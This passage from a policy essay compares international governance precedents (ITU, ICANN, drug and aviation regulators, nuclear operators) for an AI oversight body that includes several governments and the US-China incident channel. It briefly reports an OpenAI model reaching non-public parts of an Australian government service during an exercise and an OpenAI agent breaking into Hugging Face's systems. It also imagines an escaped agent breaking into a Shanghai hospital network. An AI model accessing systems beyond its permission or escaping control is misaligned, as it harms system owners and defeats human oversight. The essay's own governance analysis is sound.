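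When staff leave to join members, the auditor should look at how they inspected those members beforehand. Suppose the 18 who joined members had inspected their future employers 20 times in their last year and reported problems twice, while their colleagues inspected the same companies 60 times and reported problems 15 times. The leavers' rate would be 10% and their colleagues' 25%, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The prospect of a job can also make people stricter. A study of 336 SEC lawyers found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because they wanted to show how good they were. A waiting period before staff can join a member they inspected would remove much of the temptation to go easy on that member, though the body might have to pay staff more.

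The delays could be the most serious finding. If four unrelated delays each fell in a random month of the three years, the chance that all four would fall in the same month is less than one in 40,000. But delays often share a cause, such as a chip shortage or a warning from the body's staff about a flaw in software that all four developers used. The auditor should check for such a warning, then ask each company for records that show when and why it postponed its launch. If one company's managers made that decision the day after a meeting with rivals, and nobody can find a technical reason for it, the auditor should refer the case to the antitrust agencies. The companies could also hide an agreement by recording minor test failures, so the auditor should have an independent tester repeat a few of those tests.

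The auditor could not detect capture by a president from any of these figures. It would also have to examine the supervisor, for instance by comparing how long the supervisor took to decide each developer's appeal. Suppose it took 20 days for a company whose chief executive had praised the president and 95 days for one whose chief executive had criticized him. The second appeal may have been more complicated. A body with only a dozen members will produce too few appeals to test this statistically, so the auditor will have to read both case files.

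## Bringing in more than one government

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An American oversight body could write rules against such accidents and fine developers that broke them, but Australians would have no vote on those rules and no right to find out what had gone wrong.

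### What changes when several states join

As more governments join an oversight body, each will reveal fewer secrets to the group. A good test of an AI model's hacking skills, for example, shows an attacker which methods work, so a government will share it only with countries it trusts.

When more than one government is involved, officials also stop being neutral between developers. An American supervisor has little reason to prefer OpenAI to Google, but a French official may well prefer France's Mistral to both. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month, the Commerce Department further restricted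 China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These export controls may be wise, but they give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that an American proposal to slow AI development is another way to stay ahead.

Power is also very unequal, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. If every state had one vote, countries without a single frontier developer could outvote the United States and China. Weighting votes by the size of each country's AI industry would avoid this, but most people who have to live with the technology would then have little say.

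Finally, no state can waive another's antitrust law. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and limiting exports. The companies replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's commerce ministry told the court the same. They still lost at trial in 2013, with damages of about $147 million after trebling. An appeals court threw the case out in 2021, 16 years after it began, because the two countries' laws conflicted. Developers that slow down on Beijing's orders could face similar lawsuits in the United States. Each government in an AI agreement should therefore protect the companies under its own law. The oil companies' emergency plan, for example, had both an American antitrust defense and a European exemption.

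### Four ways to divide the decisions

Existing international bodies have divided power between states and companies in at least four ways.

| Who decides | Precedent | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| States vote and companies advise | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | One vote per state |
| States and companies both vote | International Code of Conduct Association, for private security firms | Eight of 12 directors, including two from each of three groups |
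| Companies and other private groups decide, and states advise | ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names | A board majority, or 60% to reject governments' joint advice |
| National bodies recognize one another's tests | Aviation | Two-thirds of a council of states adopts minimum standards; agencies then agree on whose checks to accept |

The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865, when 20 European states agreed on rules for international telegrams. It now has more than 190 member states, and hundreds of companies pay to join its technical work. It has been useful for dividing up radio frequencies and satellite orbits, because every country suffers if signals interfere. It has done worse on political questions. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, only 89 of the 144 countries entitled to sign a revised telecommunications treaty signed it. The United States and most European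 countries refused, partly because they feared government control of the internet. A majority of states could likewise pass a strict AI treaty, but it would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out.

The security firms' association grew out of a scandal in 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. Six years later, governments, security companies and human rights groups founded the association in Geneva to monitor a code of conduct. Each of the three sides has four seats on the board. The voting rule stops any side from being ignored, but it also lets three company directors block a decision. The association can't issue fines, and its strongest penalty is expulsion. Expulsion hurts a firm whose customers require membership, as the US State Department has for some contracts, but it couldn't affect Russia's Wagner Group, which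 never joined.

ICANN is a California nonprofit whose 16 voting directors come from several communities, including engineers, ordinary users and companies that sell domain names. More than 180 governments sit on its Governmental Advisory Committee, which has a seat on the board but no vote. In 2012 Amazon applied to run web addresses ending in ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the Amazon region, the committee advised against the application, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board should have examined the governments' reasons instead of simply deferring to them. Amazon eventually got the addresses. Governments can live with losing a dispute over a web address, but they would hardly accept a purely advisory role on AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

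In aviation, a 1944 treaty requires states to accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, as long as the certificates meet common minimum standards. The American and European agencies go further and rely on much of each other's detailed work, so manufacturers do not have to repeat it. The Boeing 737 MAX, which European officials had accepted after the American agency approved it, showed the risk of this reliance. When a second one crashed in March 2019, China and Europe grounded the plane before the United States did. The European agency then examined the changes for itself and cleared the plane about two months after its American counterpart.

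Recognition continued after that failure because each side could suspend it. The United States also checks the agencies it relies on. In 2014 it lowered its rating of India's aviation regulator, which kept Indian airlines from adding flights to American cities for more than a year.

### How drug regulators and companies write rules together

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat the same studies for each regulator. In April 1990 the regulators and drug industry associations of all three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The six founders each had the same number of seats on its steering committee. The ICH is the closest precedent for an international AI body on which both governments and competing companies sit.

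A guideline begins when a group of experts from regulators and industry tries to agree on a technical text. The members confirm that the experts agree, and the regulators turn the text into a draft. They publish it for comment in their own countries, and the experts revise it. The regulators then adopt the final version, and each puts it into effect under its own law. Industry can argue at length but doesn't vote on adoption.

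Before 2015, regulators already made the final decision on guidelines, but the ICH's structure gave the founding industry associations an unusually prominent place. In October 2015, the ICH became an association under Swiss law, with an assembly of all its members. The reform made the regulators' leading role more explicit and opened membership to others. The drug regulators of Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016, and China's joined in 2017. Makers of generic drugs also got a seat. A new regulator must have put several basic guidelines into practice before it can become a full member and vote on new ones.

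The results are good for companies and probably for patients. Since the early 2000s, companies have been able to use largely the same application format in all three founding regions. Regulators have also stopped requiring some duplicate animal studies.

Critics think industry gained too much. The ICH cut the standard length of long-term toxicity studies in rats to six months, although some regulators had wanted twelve. Its experts had concluded that the extra months rarely revealed anything important. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that the organization was presenting lower safety standards as scientific progress. An outsider can't easily settle this dispute, but the companies saved money on every shortened study, and their experts took part in discussions where patients' groups had no seat.

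Academic researchers had a different complaint. In 2016 more than a hundred of them signed an open letter saying that the guideline on running clinical trials imposed needless costs on nonprofit trials. The ICH consulted academics more widely for the next revision, but it didn't adopt the main text until January 2025. Start-ups could have a similar problem with AI tests that suit large developers.

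An AI council could divide the work the same way. Developers would help draft test methods, but only governments would adopt them, and each would enforce them at home. China's membership is encouraging because it didn't require American drug companies to reveal their secrets to Chinese ones. The guidelines describe how to test a drug, and the results for a particular drug go to the regulators reviewing it.

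The comparison with the ICH has limits. Every founding regulator of the ICH could already keep a drug off the market, but the United States has no such regulator for AI. Drug companies also wanted common rules because they were paying for the same tests three times. An AI developer that faces few mandatory tests today has less to gain from common rules. ICH guidelines also often take several years, so an AI council would need a fast procedure for updating tests.

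### Nuclear operators across the Cold War

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gives no government a seat of its own, although states own many of its members. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, companies and state enterprises that ran reactors decided that an accident anywhere would hurt all of them. They founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, with regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Engineers from East and West began to visit each other's plants and exchange incident reports, and later conducted formal reviews like those of INPO in the United States.

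WANO shows that experts can discuss safety even when their governments are hostile to each other. Its reports are confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes. But confidentiality also makes it hard to judge how much the reviews help, and WANO can't force a member to act on its findings. The operator of the Fukushima plant had been a member for more than two decades before the 2011 disaster. Afterward, WANO decided to review plants more often and pay more attention to their design and emergency plans.

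AI developers compete for customers, which a Hungarian reactor and an American one did not. An engineer who toured a rival's test environment could learn too much about its next model. Developers could still compare how they shut down runaway agents or keep test systems off the internet, with independent evaluators making the visits instead of rival engineers.

### The network of AI safety institutes

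Governments have already started to cooperate on testing. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China isn't a member. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

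The members develop and try out test methods together. In their first exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Another exercise tested models in ten languages, and safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. This work matters because no government can rely on a foreign test until it knows that two competent testers would get similar results.

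Developers aren't members of the network and have no votes in it. Some have attended its events, and several give individual institutes access to their models. The network can't approve or block a model, and its members haven't promised to accept each other's findings. So it isn't a shared body, though it could become the technical half of a system of mutual recognition.

### American plans for the rest of the world

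Most of the 2026 proposals start with an American body and expect other countries to follow it. Thomas makes the strongest case against giving foreign companies votes, arguing that, apart from the problem of security clearances, Congress would never let a Chinese company probe the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Thomas adds that foreign companies shouldn't write rules that American courts will enforce, and that they already list their shares in New York under rules they didn't help write.

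This is convincing for Chinese developers and for secret tests, but less so for a Canadian or French developer that wants a say in the format of incident reports. The financial comparison is also incomplete. The American subsidiaries of foreign banks such as UBS and Barclays are voting members of FINRA. An AI law could treat the American subsidiary of an allied developer similarly, as long as the subsidiary was responsible for obeying the rules and only cleared staff saw the secret tests.

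To enforce the rules on foreign companies, Thomas would forbid cloud providers and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the American version. For open-weight models, the supervisor could keep a registry of those that had passed publicly funded tests. Businesses could use only registered models, and would have to attest that they hadn't weakened the models' safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could get around these rules, but expects them to cover most business use. Criminal gangs, however, would ignore the registry.

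In the long run, Thomas favors reciprocity, an idea from Google. Countries with a reciprocity agreement would automatically treat a model as verified if Google's proposed FARO had verified it. This would spare developers dozens of similar tests, but it would also remove a second opinion. If two independent testers each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. With automatic recognition, the chance of missing it is 10% again, and the home country may want its own leading developer to pass.

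A safer arrangement would have governments accept one another's test results but make their own decisions about release. They could rerun a small sample of the tests and suspend recognition if the results didn't match, much as in aviation. This would save most of the work, because reading a test report is much faster than repeating the test.

Hassabis hopes that an American standards body would become the basis for international standards, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he briefed European officials before publishing the plan. The size of the American market gives foreign developers a good reason to take the body's tests, but it doesn't give their governments a vote, and those governments may hesitate to depend on Washington. The suspension of two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 applied worldwide, as Washington Examiner's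 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* notes, so foreign customers lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

OpenAI's position has developed over the year. In May its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, suggested a global organization that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Two weeks later Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described American state and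 federal rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

OpenAI pressed for standards again on September 9, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. Later that month, the company asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure around the world to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

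Altman's offer of access is more questionable. It would give smaller countries a reason to follow the rules, which the ITU often can't do. But OpenAI sells the technology offered as the reward, so a forum that decides who may have it would also decide who may become OpenAI's customer. Governments should make that decision without the developers' votes.

Other countries also have an alternative in China, which announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. If the American body offers them rules but no influence, some may adopt Chinese standards instead, and developers would face two systems that don't recognize each other.

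### The US-China incident channel

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI, which promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", while the Chinese government's otherwise very similar text said "AI incidents".

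In a speech before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved.

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after a warning.

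Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. One military line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

If an American developer's agent escaped on a Saturday night and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A useful warning would reach an engineer on duty within minutes and explain which systems the agent had entered and how to stop it. It should include evidence the engineer could check, such as the network addresses the agent was using, because a government that was attacking might also claim the break-in was an accident. The warning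 wouldn't need to reveal how the model works.

The channel works only if the developer tells Washington first, so it depends on domestic reporting rules. It also needs someone at each end who understands the problem and has the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that neither country has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

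Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, based partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. That is sensible, although China suspended those talks after the Speaker of the U.S. House visited Taiwan in 2022. Frequent routine messages might help. Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices about missile tests and similar events through special centers since 1988, so staff on both sides know that the channel works and what a normal message looks like.

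### Should Chinese developers take part?

The main argument for including Chinese developers is that their accidents and models cross borders. Americans can download many Chinese models, so they could be harmed if Moonshot or DeepSeek leaves out a safeguard. American developers will also resist a long slowdown if their Chinese rivals don't have to join it. American AI can also endanger China. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a university in Beijing, cites the OpenAI agent that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, as a reason for sustained communication.

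The arguments against are also serious. American developers already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models on a large scale, and a seat on a technical committee could make copying easier. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so an engineer from Beijing couldn't reliably promise to keep a secret from the government. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a Chinese developer had obeyed a rule, because compliance is hard to verify even inside American companies. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but consider AI so important for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

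These objections apply much more to some of a body's work than to the rest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a dialogue in which the two sides describe how they assess and reduce specific risks, without negotiating anything. The table applies the same idea to an oversight body's functions.

| Function | Part for Chinese developers | What stays secret |
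|---|---|---|
| Definitions and report formats | Help draft them | Nothing |
| Warnings about incidents | Send and receive them through their government | How the model works |
| Methods for containing agents | Describe their own and comment on others' | The defenses of particular data centers |
| Tests of dangerous skills | Help write general standards for a reliable test | The test questions and detailed results |
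| Access to rivals' unreleased models | None | Everything about the models |
| Votes on rules for the US market | None | Not applicable |
| A joint slowdown | Obey their own government's order | Training records, except what inspectors need |

Agreeing on definitions is a good first step for governments. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted before the September talks that the two countries would try to agree on what counts as a frontier model. Developers can work on such terms in existing standards bodies. OpenAI contributes to the international committee on AI standards, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. China's national standards body is a member of that committee.

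The last row of the table is by far the hardest. China and the United States would each want proof that the other's developers had stopped, but neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best data centers soon. The two governments could begin with something they can check from outside, such as a promise that developers won't publish the weights of a model that has failed an agreed test. Anyone can download a published model and run the test, so a broken promise would be easy to discover, though by then nobody could recall the copies.
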